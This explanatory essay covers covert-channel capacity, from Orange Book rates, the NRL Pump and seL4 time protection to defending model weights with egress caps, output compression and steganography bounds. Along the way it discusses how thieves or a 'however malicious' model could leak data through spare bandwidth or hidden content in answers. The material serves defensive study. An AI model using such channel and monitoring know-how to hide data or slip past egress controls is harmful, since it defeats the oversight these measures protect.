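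The sum of the channels' capacities is a safe upper limit on the total leak only if the noise in each channel is independent of the noise in the others. In Millen's two-state machine, the capacity is zero as long as the other users' flips are unpredictable. A second channel that revealed those flips would raise the capacity to one bit per trial, even if it carried nothing from the sender. The Orange Book did not require evaluators to consider combined channels, so the total leak from an evaluated system could be larger than any single figure in its documents.

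### Why evaluators wanted the maximum

The Orange Book requires developers to determine the maximum bandwidth of each channel they find. A typical rate would be lower and perhaps more realistic, but it would depend on conditions the evaluator cannot foresee. A busy time-sharing system has plenty of noise, while a single-user workstation may have almost none, and a sender could also wait until there is little noise. Gligor therefore tells analysts to assume that only the sender and receiver are running.

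The guide likewise assumes that synchronization takes no time. The two programs need some way to stay in step, which slows them down, but they agree on it privately and the evaluator cannot predict it. Maximum rates are also easier to check, because a second team can recreate a machine with no other programs running more reliably than a typical day's workload.

If this caution makes the estimate too high, the system will be slower than necessary for everyone, because designers use a channel's estimated rate to decide how much to slow it. An estimate that is too low leaves a leak that nobody has planned for.

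Capacity is also a long-run rate, so it does not directly apply to what Gligor calls transient channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist. The total amount transferred matters more than the speed for these channels, and for any secret only a few bits long.

### Upper bounds and measured rates

An upper bound on capacity limits every sender covered by its assumptions, but a measured rate is only a lower bound, because another sender might do much better. Shieh's experiments gave lower rates than the estimated maximum, which Shieh attributes to noise and load from other users. Lower rates are expected if the estimates were sound, but they do not prove it, because a badly designed sender would also have fallen short.

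Even a calculated maximum may apply to only one way of using a channel. Mathur and Keefe had analysed a database in which a secret program could delay an unclassified program's update, so that it took five steps instead of four. They argued that two signals with the shortest possible durations gave the maximum bandwidth. If each step takes a millisecond, durations of 4 and 5 give 223 bits per second. Moskowitz and Miller objected that the secret program might be able to choose longer delays as well, such as two or three steps. The equation then has a term for every possible duration:

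x^(−4) + x^(−5) + x^(−6) + … = 1.

This simplifies to x^(−4) + x^(−1) = 1, which gives a capacity of 465 bits per second, more than twice the original figure. Mathur and Keefe's calculation was nearly right for a sender with two signals, but it was not an upper bound on the channel's capacity. The higher figure is an upper bound for any sender who delays the update by whole steps, though a sender who could use fractions of a step could exceed it.

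Recent hardware research often reports a capacity figure that is between a measurement and a bound. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, calculates "channel capacity" by multiplying the raw bit rate by 1 − h(e). This uses Shannon's correction for errors, but the raw bit rate depends on the particular sender the researchers built, so the figure can rise when someone builds a better one. In *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026), a new technique achieved about 13 times the rate of an older one in the same evaluation.

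A designer can bound a channel's capacity regardless of the sender's skill by restricting what the sender can output. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) does this for an advertising system in which an untrusted AI model runs in the user's browser and assigns the user to a professional category. The model passes its answer to a small piece of trusted code, which checks that it is on a fixed list, randomly changes it some of the time, and releases it at most once a week to each website. The category has four parts, and the capacity of each is log₂ of the number of permitted values minus the entropy of the random changes. For two values, this is 1 − h(e), where h(e) is the binary entropy of the probability e that the value is changed. The four capacities are 1.24, 1.34, 1.45 and 1.26 bits, which add up to about 5.3 bits per website per week because the channels are independent.

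The paper proves that this limit holds for any model, "however malicious". It estimates that the model would need more than three weeks to leak an 18-bit browser fingerprint (technical details that help identify a user) through one website. Rinberg and colleagues prove a similar limit on how much weight data can leave a server in a model's answers, under some assumptions about trust and cryptography.

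The advertising proof assumes that the category is the model's only output. If the model could also affect something else the website can observe, such as page load time, the proof would still limit the leak through the category, but not the total leak. The analyst would have to find the second channel, estimate its capacity and add that to the capacity of the first.

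## What rates secure-systems evaluation accepted, and how channels were handled

The Orange Book sorts computer systems into classes by how much assurance they offer, and its covert channel requirements begin at class B2. A developer seeking a B2 rating had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum capacity of each. The system had to be able to record the events involved in using these channels. The developer also had to document the trade-offs in restricting them, state the capacity of any known storage channel that the audit mechanism would miss, and test the measures meant to slow them.

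Class B3 extended the search and the estimates to timing channels, but did not extend the audit requirement to them. Class A1, the highest, required formal methods of analysis and required the developer to justify leaving any identified channel in place.

None of these classes sets a maximum capacity. The Orange Book's well-known rates come from its separate guideline, which gives them as a rough indication of what rate is too high.

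### Three rates and their reasons

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* counts a capacity above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It argues that a system hardly deserves to be called secure if it can leak information as fast as a common device normally outputs it. It considers channels below 1 bit per second "acceptable in most application environments" because slowing them further could be very expensive. It also says that a system should be able to audit, "wherever possible", the use of channels that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. The reason it gives is that auditing need not slow the system down, but this does not explain why the threshold is 0.1 bits per second.

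Later summaries can make these rates sound stricter than they are. Gligor, for example, reads the guideline as advice to eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible, but the original calls only for the ability to audit them. The guideline also acknowledges that some systems cannot remove every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still run at a reasonable speed.

Gligor considers the two lower limits poorly justified, because the harm depends on what is leaking. One of his examples is a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits, on a system with a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. A thief could extract about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably catch the thief long before the whole collection was copied. Gligor calls this threat negligible, although that assumes no single image matters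 much. His other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of just 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under eleven minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

The same contrast applies to AI companies. At 100 bits per second, weights the size of Kimi K3's would take nearly 4,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take less than three seconds.

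### Removing a channel

Gligor's guide covers three ways to handle a known channel: removing it, slowing it, or leaving it open and recording its use. Removing it usually means that the two programs stop sharing a resource. If each security level has its own fixed portion of memory, no program can signal to another level by using memory up. But some portions will sit idle while programs at other levels run short, which can slow the system significantly. Dividing other resources slows the system less. Unix can keep a separate set of names for message queues and similar objects at each security level with little loss of speed.

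Designers cannot divide a bus, the wiring that connects processors to memory, but they can control its use by letting programs run at the same time only if they have the same security level. This wastes little processor time when many programs at one level are waiting to run. In the worst case, every waiting program has a different level, and all but one of the processors are idle.

A designer can also remove the feature that causes the channel. Lampson's bill is an easy case, because the operator can set uniform usage limits or produce a separate bill for each security level. The Unix rule against deleting a non-empty folder is much harder to remove, because existing programs rely on it.

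### Slowing a channel

Designers can slow a channel by adding noise. Most Unix-like systems number new processes in sequence, so a program can tell from the numbers whether another program has started one. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make that capacity negligible, with almost no loss of speed.

"Fuzzy time", which Hu introduced in 1991, loosens the connection between real time and the time programs can observe. It slowed a VAX computer by 5 to 6%. A cruder way to add noise is to run dummy programs that change the shared variable at random, but these take processor time away from everyone.

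Designers can also add delays, ideally only when a system call returns an error. Delaying only errors works best where the sender signals by using up a resource, because ordinary programs rarely trigger those errors.

The delay may be too short if the designer assumes that the sender uses every signal equally often. Suppose a channel has two signals of 20 milliseconds each, and the designer wants to reduce it to 1 bit per second by delaying only the signal that ends in an error. Lengthening that signal to 1.98 seconds would be enough if the sender used both equally often. But a sender who mostly used the quick signal could still send about 2.5 bits per second, according to the root equation for signals of different lengths. The slow signal would have to last about 6.2 seconds to bring the capacity down to 1 bit per second.

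Deciding where in the code to put the delay can also be hard. If designers put it close to the system call, they can choose the shortest delay that works for each call and channel, but they have to cover every call separately. Sometimes two channels use the same error message, so the code at that level can't determine which channel is in use. A delay deeper in the system covers many calls, but it has to be long enough for the fastest of them, which slows the others more than necessary. Gligor recommends delays that administrators can adjust, partly because the same operating system may later run on faster hardware.

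### Auditing a channel

Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on the risk of discovery to deter people from using it. For this to work, the records must identify the sender and receiver, users must not be able to avoid being recorded, and innocent activity must not look like signalling. The Orange Book requires only that a system be capable of such auditing. Gligor notes that this weakens the deterrent, because administrators may never turn auditing on.

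The audit records of the time listed the program, the file or other object, their security levels, the type of event, and whether it succeeded. They did not list the shared variable that a covert channel would use. If an operation fails because a table is full, an auditor can sometimes infer that the program has learned something about the table. If the operation succeeds, the auditor often cannot tell whether the program was sending, receiving or just doing its work, since the same operation can serve all three purposes. This ambiguity can cause false alarms and lets users disguise real signalling.

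In 1990, Shieh and Gligor worked out fixes for auditing covert channels in Secure Xenix, which included recording the variables that the channels use. The system must then produce a record on every code path that changes or reads one of these variables. Some timing channels, such as those through a shared bus, remain impractical to audit.

Even a complete audit record does not reveal what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. Gligor writes that only a constant stream of zeros or ones is unambiguously noise. An auditor can still estimate how much might have leaked, which helps assess the damage.

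Gligor considers noisy channels harder to audit correctly than noiseless ones, and suggests that spies may therefore be more likely to use some of them, such as the channel through process numbers. Adding noise to reduce a channel's capacity may also make its use harder to prove.

### The Pump

Some covert channels exist because permitted communication needs a reply. Under the military policy, a less secret system, "Low", may send messages to a more secret one, "High", but High may not send anything back. Low needs acknowledgements to tell whether its messages have arrived, but High can then signal to Low by choosing when to acknowledge each message.

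In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) proposed putting a trusted device between the two systems. The Pump stores each message from Low in a buffer and acknowledges it, and High collects the message later. While the buffer has room, the Pump can acknowledge messages without waiting for High. Once the buffer is full, Low has to wait until High removes a message, so High can again control the timing of acknowledgements.

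The Pump is therefore designed to keep the buffer from filling up. It calculates the average time High took to accept recent messages, and delays its acknowledgements to Low so that they arrive at about the same average rate. It draws each delay at random from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. If the delays had a fixed upper limit, Low could attribute any longer delay to High with certainty.

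To send a signal, High has to change the average, which takes many messages. Suppose the shortest possible time for an acknowledgement is t, and the buffer holds n messages. Kang and Moskowitz compare these bounds:

ordinary protocol: 1/t; Pump: 1/(nt).

If t is 1 millisecond, the ordinary protocol could leak up to 1,000 bits per second. A buffer of 1,000 messages would reduce the bound to 1 bit per second, a rate usually acceptable under the Orange Book's guideline.

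This is a calculation, not a measurement, and one step is informal. Kang and Moskowitz consider three strategies that High might use. For the one in which High signals only through the average, they write that a full analysis would be complicated and that they "feel" the bound still holds. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), a group that included both of the Pump's inventors, later modelled the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback and derived an upper bound on its capacity.

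The simplest alternative, sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals, would close the channel but force everyone to work at the slowest pace that High might need. The Pump follows High's actual pace, so it loses very little performance when nobody is trying to signal. Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, report that the basic design performs as well as an ordinary store-and-forward protocol.

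The inventors built two prototypes. One ran on an operating system with a B3 rating and controlled the timing of acknowledgements between applications. The other ran on a personal computer under DOS and controlled the timing of acknowledgements in TCP, the protocol that checks whether data has arrived. Network software acknowledges data at several levels, and the inventors stress that High must not be able to influence the timing at the levels a prototype doesn't control.

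### Time protection in seL4

The Pump controls one known path between two systems. Programs that share a processor have many more paths between them, including caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can push another's data out of a cache, and the second program can detect this because its next access to that data takes longer.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved, with machine-checked proofs, that it has no storage channels through any state the kernel knows about. The proofs do not cover timing. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, modified seL4 to close timing channels as well, mostly by removing what programs share. They divided the larger caches between groups of programs, called domains, by controlling which parts of memory each domain could use. Each domain also got its own copy of the kernel,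 because programs could otherwise signal through the parts of the cache that held the kernel's code.

Operating systems generally cannot divide the smallest caches in this way, so the modified kernel clears them whenever it switches domains. Clearing them creates a new timing channel, because it takes longer the more data the previous program changed. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it lets the next program run. It can also stop one domain's devices from interrupting another.

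To test this, Ge and colleagues ran a sender and a receiver and estimated the mutual information between the sender's signals and the receiver's timings. Random variation makes this estimate slightly positive even if nothing leaks, so they shuffled the data 100 times to break any real connection and calculated how large an estimate chance alone could plausibly produce. The table shows some of the results in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per signal. L1 is the smallest cache and L2 is larger.

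| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, L1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, L2 cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, cache-clearing time | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

In this table, only the x86 L2 cache still has a clear leak. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data before a program requests it. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the threshold of 4.1.

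In a separate test on x86, a channel through the shared kernel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Separate kernels cut this to 0.6 millibits, which Ge and colleagues call closed or negligible. At the same pace, that is about 0.3 bits per second, which would be acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book's guideline, though the channel should be auditable.

The sender used each signal equally often, so these figures are not upper bounds on capacity. If the true mutual information in such a test is zero, the capacity is zero too, but failing to measure a leak does not prove that there is none.

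The protection added fairly little overhead. Switching between domains took about 30 microseconds on x86, compared with 271 microseconds for clearing all the caches. In tests of four programs, with the waiting time included, the worst slowdown was 5.5%, and some programs ran faster because other programs no longer disturbed their share of the cache.

The larger drawback is that only one domain can run at a time, even on a multicore processor. Otherwise, programs could signal through the memory bus, and Ge and colleagues thought current hardware probably could not prevent this. They did not try to stop covert channels in public clouds, where customers' programs run side by side and can also communicate with the outside world.

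Later work has tried to give the kernel better hardware and stronger proofs. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave a simple open-source processor an instruction that clears the vulnerable state and makes the switching time independent of what ran before. *fence.t.s* (2024) extends this approach to a faster processor that executes instructions out of order.

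*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that time protection can be proved if the hardware meets certain conditions. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on seL4's existing information-flow proofs, which assume that each domain runs in fixed time slots. Such a proof would cover senders that nobody has thought to test, but only on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.

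### From the Orange Book to SC-31

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, has no equivalent of the three rates. Its requirements to limit, eliminate or monitor forbidden information flows are optional, and whoever writes a product's security specification sets the maximum capacity. Early versions also had separate requirements for covert channel analysis, but version 3.1, from 2006, dropped them and left evaluators to look for covert channels as part of the general search for vulnerabilities.

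NIST's SC-31 control does not set a rate either. Organisations that adopt it decide whether it covers storage channels, timing channels or both. They can also choose to reduce a channel's capacity to a target they set, test whether some of the channels are exploitable, or measure capacity on the system in normal operation. Such measurements may be lower than the channel's maximum capacity, which is the figure the Orange Book called for, because other programs add noise.

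Because SC-31 is optional, an organisation can meet even NIST's high-impact baseline without estimating a covert channel's capacity. NIST gives examples of systems for which the analysis is worthwhile, including those that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. A company that serves a valuable model to customers is in a similar position, but it would have to decide for itself how many bits per second of leakage to accept.

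## Limiting how fast data can leave the cluster

For model weights, a company can choose an acceptable rate by working backwards from the size of the files. Suppose that everything leaving the machines that hold the weights has to pass through one link, and that a device on the link enforces an egress limit, a cap on all outgoing data per unit of time. If the weights take up S bytes and the cap is R bytes per day, removing them takes at least

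T = S / R

days. At 100 gigabytes a day, weights the size of Kimi K3's would take more than two weeks.

The calculation holds regardless of how the thief got in, which servers they control or how they encode the data. If a link carries at most R bytes a day, the covert channels behind it can't leak more than R bytes a day in total, so defenders don't have to find each channel and estimate its capacity. This assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the limiter or get data out another way, including through the timing of messages on the link. The argument also relies on the weights being very large, because a cap of 100 gigabytes a day still allows about 9.3 million bits per second, more than 90,000 times the rate classed as high in the Orange Book's guideline.

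### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked through this defence in a February 2024 blog post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Specialists already knew the basic idea. A company cannot set the cap below the amount of data its customers need, so the defence depends on how large the model is compared with the amount of text it writes.

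Greenblatt expected the comparison to be fairly favourable for a company's best model. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to spend a training budget, imply about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. If a company expected a model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. Greenblatt therefore guessed that a model would process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. Most of the tokens processed in use also come from prompts, which never have to leave the data centre.

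These assumptions still leave a wide range. If each parameter takes one byte and output compresses to 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt considered optimistic, a model that writes as many tokens as it trained on would send out a quarter of the size of its weights over its lifetime. A model that writes a hundred times as many tokens would send out 25 times the size of its weights. Cheap, popular models are harder to protect because companies deliberately keep them small and use them to write far more tokens per parameter.

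Greenblatt illustrated the favourable case with a hypothetical future GPT-6 that has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book for every person on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens come to 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, that is 10 terabytes, so a thief who took over the entire outgoing link for the whole period would get a tenth of the weights.

The proposed design has two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model, and the outer one serves customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the company can accept losing, so the inner data centre only has to send the information that the weaker model would not have predicted. Discarded drafts and most of the valuable model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside. Researchers who use the valuable model heavily can work from a neighbouring facility with its own upload limit.

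The inner data centre would have a single entrance and thick concrete walls, and guards would search everyone who left. Several independent devices would measure the traffic on the outgoing cable, and the cable would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly even if the devices failed. The company could also keep reordering the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would be hard to fit together.

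Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that such a scheme could fairly cheaply force thieves to break the data centre's physical security, for instance by carrying the weights out on a drive. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees. These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security and had not had experts review the post. He also pointed out that attackers who took over the data centre could use the model there, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent.

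The post includes one small experiment on compression, in which Fabien Roger trained a larger open model on question-and-answer examples, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted the larger one's answers. The result was below 1 bit per token, though only for answers generated at temperature zero. Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits would probably take further measures, such as training the larger model to be more predictable to the smaller one.

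### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 Standard

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these controls as more experimental than the company's other new security measures, many of which follow established practice. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusually heavy. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would have great difficulty stealing the weights before someone noticed.

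This aim is more modest than making theft by upload impossible, because the cap only has to hold until defenders detect the theft and respond. Introducing the controls also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. The protections as a whole were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target the company specifically.

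Anthropic kept its egress limits in 2026. In a February risk report, it listed them first among ten notable protections and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is of the next report, egress limits were still among the ten, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the protections without identifying which six. The blogger also relays Anthropic's warning that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

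Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, which leaves fewer links that need a rate cap. Anthropic's public descriptions do not give the capped rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) requires hardware that caps the flow of data out of each "Weight Enclave", the isolated area where machines can access the weights directly. The hardware has to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. Organisations should set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that a theft would take unacceptably long. The draft also calls for traffic monitoring and checks for steganography, but the physical cap is meant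 to protect the weights if these fail.

To stay under the cap, an organisation can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or process results there before sending them out. For example, it could remove the model's reasoning from the answers, or send out only the plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside carry it out. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves may not be directly networked to each other. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

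The requirement assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, organisations need other controls, according to the draft. The assumption is plausible for a laboratory that keeps its models for its own research, but much less certain for a company with millions of customers. The bandwidth thresholds are also undecided in the draft.

### A worked example

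A company that serves customers has to send out text, but it can compress the text first. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of doing this. An accompanying blog post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), estimates how much each would help a company that has a 1-terabyte model and sends out 1 terabyte of text a day. Without compression, the company cannot set the cap on outgoing data below 1 terabyte a day, so the weights could leave in one day.

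Compression does not slow a thief by itself. It helps because the company can then lower the cap. If D is the daily amount of text and compression reduces it to a fraction c of its size, the minimum time becomes

T = S / (cD).

| Treatment of the text | Fraction of original size | Test data | Minimum time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | 1 day |
| Lossless, general model | 0.18 | Chatbot conversations | 5 days |
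| Lossless, specialised models | 0.09 | Chatbot conversations | 10 days |
| Rewriting, then lossless | About 0.03 | Maths and code problems | 20 days |
| Question-asking | 0.0006 to 0.004 | Maths, science and code problems | 250 days, if it worked reliably |

The times are rough estimates. The measured fractions for rewriting, 0.034 to 0.039, would give 26 to 29 days, but the post instead doubles its figure for lossless compression. The 250 days for question-asking come from the least favourable fraction in the range. The test data also changes partway down the table, from conversations to maths answers. Even without specialised models or rewriting, the maths answers compressed to 0.073 of their size, compared with 0.18 for the conversations, so some of the improvement between rows comes from text that is easier to compress.

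Published research has also compressed model weights substantially, which would shorten every estimate in the table.

### Lossless compression

Lossless compression lets the receiver recover exactly the text the model wrote. Rinberg and colleagues use arithmetic coding, which needs a probability for every possible next token, and a language model already computes these. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits and one with probability 0.001 takes about 10. The sender and receiver run the same small model, and the receiver uses the model's probabilities to turn the bits back into tokens.

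The average cost per token is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for any error in the small model's probabilities:

H(P,Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where P is the true distribution of the text, Q is the small model's estimate and KL measures the mismatch between them. No lossless method can get the average below H(P), but a better small model can reduce the penalty.

Rinberg and colleagues reduced the compressed size of text by specialising the small model. They sorted a public collection of chatbot conversations into 50 topics and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that tunes a model to one kind of text. On conversations kept out of training, the right adapter reduced the compressed size from 0.18 of the original to 0.09. Even the wrong adapters reduced it to 0.13 on average. A program that chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone picked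 the right topic only 55% of the time, but the compressed size was still 0.10 of the original. On a second collection of conversations, the right adapter reduced the fraction from 0.17 to 0.10.

Results varied by topic, from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for creative writing and general chat. According to the blog post, the savings depend heavily on the text, so a company would have to measure them on its own traffic. AI agents that write long programs or call tools may produce text quite unlike a chatbot conversation.

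The main technical obstacle to compression is nondeterminism. Sender and receiver need exactly the same probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference between their machines can make everything after it unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they say this needs more work to be robust. A company that set its cap assuming compression always worked would have no spare capacity to resend data when it failed.

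### Rewriting the answers

Customers rarely need a model's exact original wording. In the second method, the model writes a full answer, then rewrites it as briefly as it can while keeping enough information to infer the correct answer. Arithmetic coding then compresses the rewrite. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on 90 competition maths problems and 257 short Python tasks, with Claude Opus as the writer.

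On the maths problems, the rewrites compressed to 0.039 of the original size. Generating ten rewrites and keeping the smallest reduced this to 0.034. Keeping the smallest of ten ordinary answers gave only 0.063, so asking for brevity was much more effective. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but the compressed size fell by only about half, because the model mostly removed predictable words, which took few bits to encode.

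Choosing the most compressible answer instead of a random one changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the experiment did not measure clarity, completeness or how well an answer teaches. These may matter more than brevity to a student or a patient, who would also not be able to tell that the text had been shortened. Sending a summary is reasonable for an internal research system, but it changes the product for paying customers.

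### Asking yes-or-no questions

The third method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus, the large model, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the answers have to leave the protected data centre, at one bit each. The questions don't have to be sent at all, because the data centre can run its own copy of Haiku and generate the same ones.

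Opus's full answers to the competition maths problems averaged 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits before compression, compared with ten bits for this method. But the method saves bandwidth only if Haiku ends up with a good answer, and it often did not. The table shows how often Haiku corrected itself on problems that it had failed but Opus could solve. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions, and in a third version Opus both wrote and answered the questions.

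| Problems | Number | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Python tasks (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

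The highest figure, 72.2%, comes from only twelve problems. In most rows, Haiku did almost as well with its own answers as with Opus's, which suggests that much of the improvement came from checking its work. Opus made a clearer difference on the Python tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems from many fields, but mainly when Opus also chose the questions, which the small model would have to do in a real deployment.

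The test was also easier than real use in one important way, because the model answering the questions had the correct solution. A deployed model would sometimes be wrong, and its answers could then mislead the small one. In one algebra transcript, Haiku checked every step of a solution whose basic set-up was wrong, and Opus confirmed them all. On Python tasks, Haiku asked about edge cases and type hints instead of the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

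When question-asking fails, the company can send the full answer with lossless compression, if the large model can detect the failure. Even a small share of failures would make up most of the traffic. If half of the text shrank to 0.004 of its size and the other half to 0.10, the average would be 0.052, and the 250 days in the example would fall to 19. Even if 90% of the text shrank to 0.004, the minimum would be about 74 days. According to the blog post, the method is not ready for production, and nobody has shown that it works on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing.

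### How much text companies send

The figure of 1 terabyte of text a day is a guess at OpenAI's output, and the calculation contains an error. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025. That is about a trillion tokens a day, or 2 terabytes at two bytes per token, but the paper gives 500 gigabytes. It then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as many as OpenRouter. Correcting the error raises the estimate to 4 terabytes a day and reduces all the times in the worked example to a quarter of their stated values.

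The share of output is just as uncertain. A commenter on the post suggested about 10%, also based on OpenRouter's figures, which would bring the total back down to 0.8 terabytes. The same commenter estimated that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that leading models take up 1 to 10 terabytes, and the post's author largely agreed. At those rates and sizes, sending out an uncompressed model would take a minimum of between 2.4 hours and ten days.

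The commenter's figures also allow a rough check on Greenblatt's projection that GPT-6 would write about 200 trillion tokens in six months. According to the commenter, OpenAI's developer service alone processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of that was output, six months would produce about 160 trillion tokens, close to the projection, though from all of OpenAI's models together. But the commenter's estimate of model size is 10 to 100 times smaller than the 100 terabytes Greenblatt imagined. At 0.1 bits per token, six months of output would come to about 2 terabytes, roughly the size of a leading model rather than a small fraction of it.

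### Several sites and busy hours

The formula uses the traffic on one link, while most public figures cover a whole company. If a company spreads its customers evenly over ten data centres, each needs only a tenth of the total cap, and a thief who controls one of them needs ten times as long to steal the weights. But a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, which takes only as long as stealing them from a single site with the total cap. The company therefore has to add up the caps of all the sites that one attacker might control.

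This is a practical problem for companies that sell through several clouds, because a cap at one provider doesn't slow theft from another. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed its main models as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly.

Demand also varies over the day. Suppose traffic averages 1 terabyte a day but runs at three times that rate in the busiest hour. A simple cap on speed has to allow for the peak, so it would let out up to 3 terabytes in a day, and a 1-terabyte model could leave in eight hours.

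A better method, which the blog post recommends, is to let the link exceed its average rate for short periods while enforcing a strict limit over a longer one. The limiter adds to an allowance at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of b, and every byte sent uses some of it up. The most that can leave in time t is then

b + rt.

With r at 1 terabyte a day and b at 0.2 terabytes, a 1-terabyte model would take at least 19 hours to leave the cluster, instead of eight hours under the simple cap. The limiter is also simple to check because, by the post's estimate, it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the wire's capacity sets the limit.

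### Whether anyone would notice

The minimum time assumes that the weights take up the entire link. One commenter objected that someone at OpenAI would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. The post's author agreed that this was unlikely and suggested scaling the time according to the share of traffic the thief can use. With only a tenth of the traffic, the theft would take ten days instead of one.

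Spare capacity weakens this reassurance. With the simple cap in the example, the link can carry 3 terabytes a day but customers use only one. A thief could use the remaining capacity to send out the whole model in about half a day. Customers would notice nothing because no requests would fail, so the company would have to detect the theft from the volume of traffic. A tight cap slows theft and also makes it more visible, because the thief has to displace text that customers are waiting for.

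How long the cap must delay a theft depends on how quickly the company can detect and stop it. According to the post, egress limits are meant to prevent thefts that would finish before anyone could intervene, so that monitoring and response teams have time to stop slower ones. A one-day minimum may be enough if the company can reliably detect a theft and cut the connection within an hour, but even a ten-day minimum would not help a company that never monitors its traffic.

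A thief who wants to avoid both failed requests and a jump in volume has to hide the weights in answers that customers receive. The cap still applies, but the useful limit is then how much hidden data those answers can carry. In their earlier paper on verifying model outputs, Rinberg and colleagues aim to reduce that amount until a covert theft takes days or years instead of minutes or hours.

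## Bounding what model outputs can hide

A model's answer cannot carry more hidden data than its own entropy. Shannon proved that a good code can store an answer with 700 bits of entropy in about 700 bits on average. If a random 1,000-bit message could be read from that answer, the code would also compress those 1,000 random bits to about 700 on average, which is impossible.

If answers with hidden messages have to look exactly like honest ones, the highest possible rate is

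R = H(D) / E[L]

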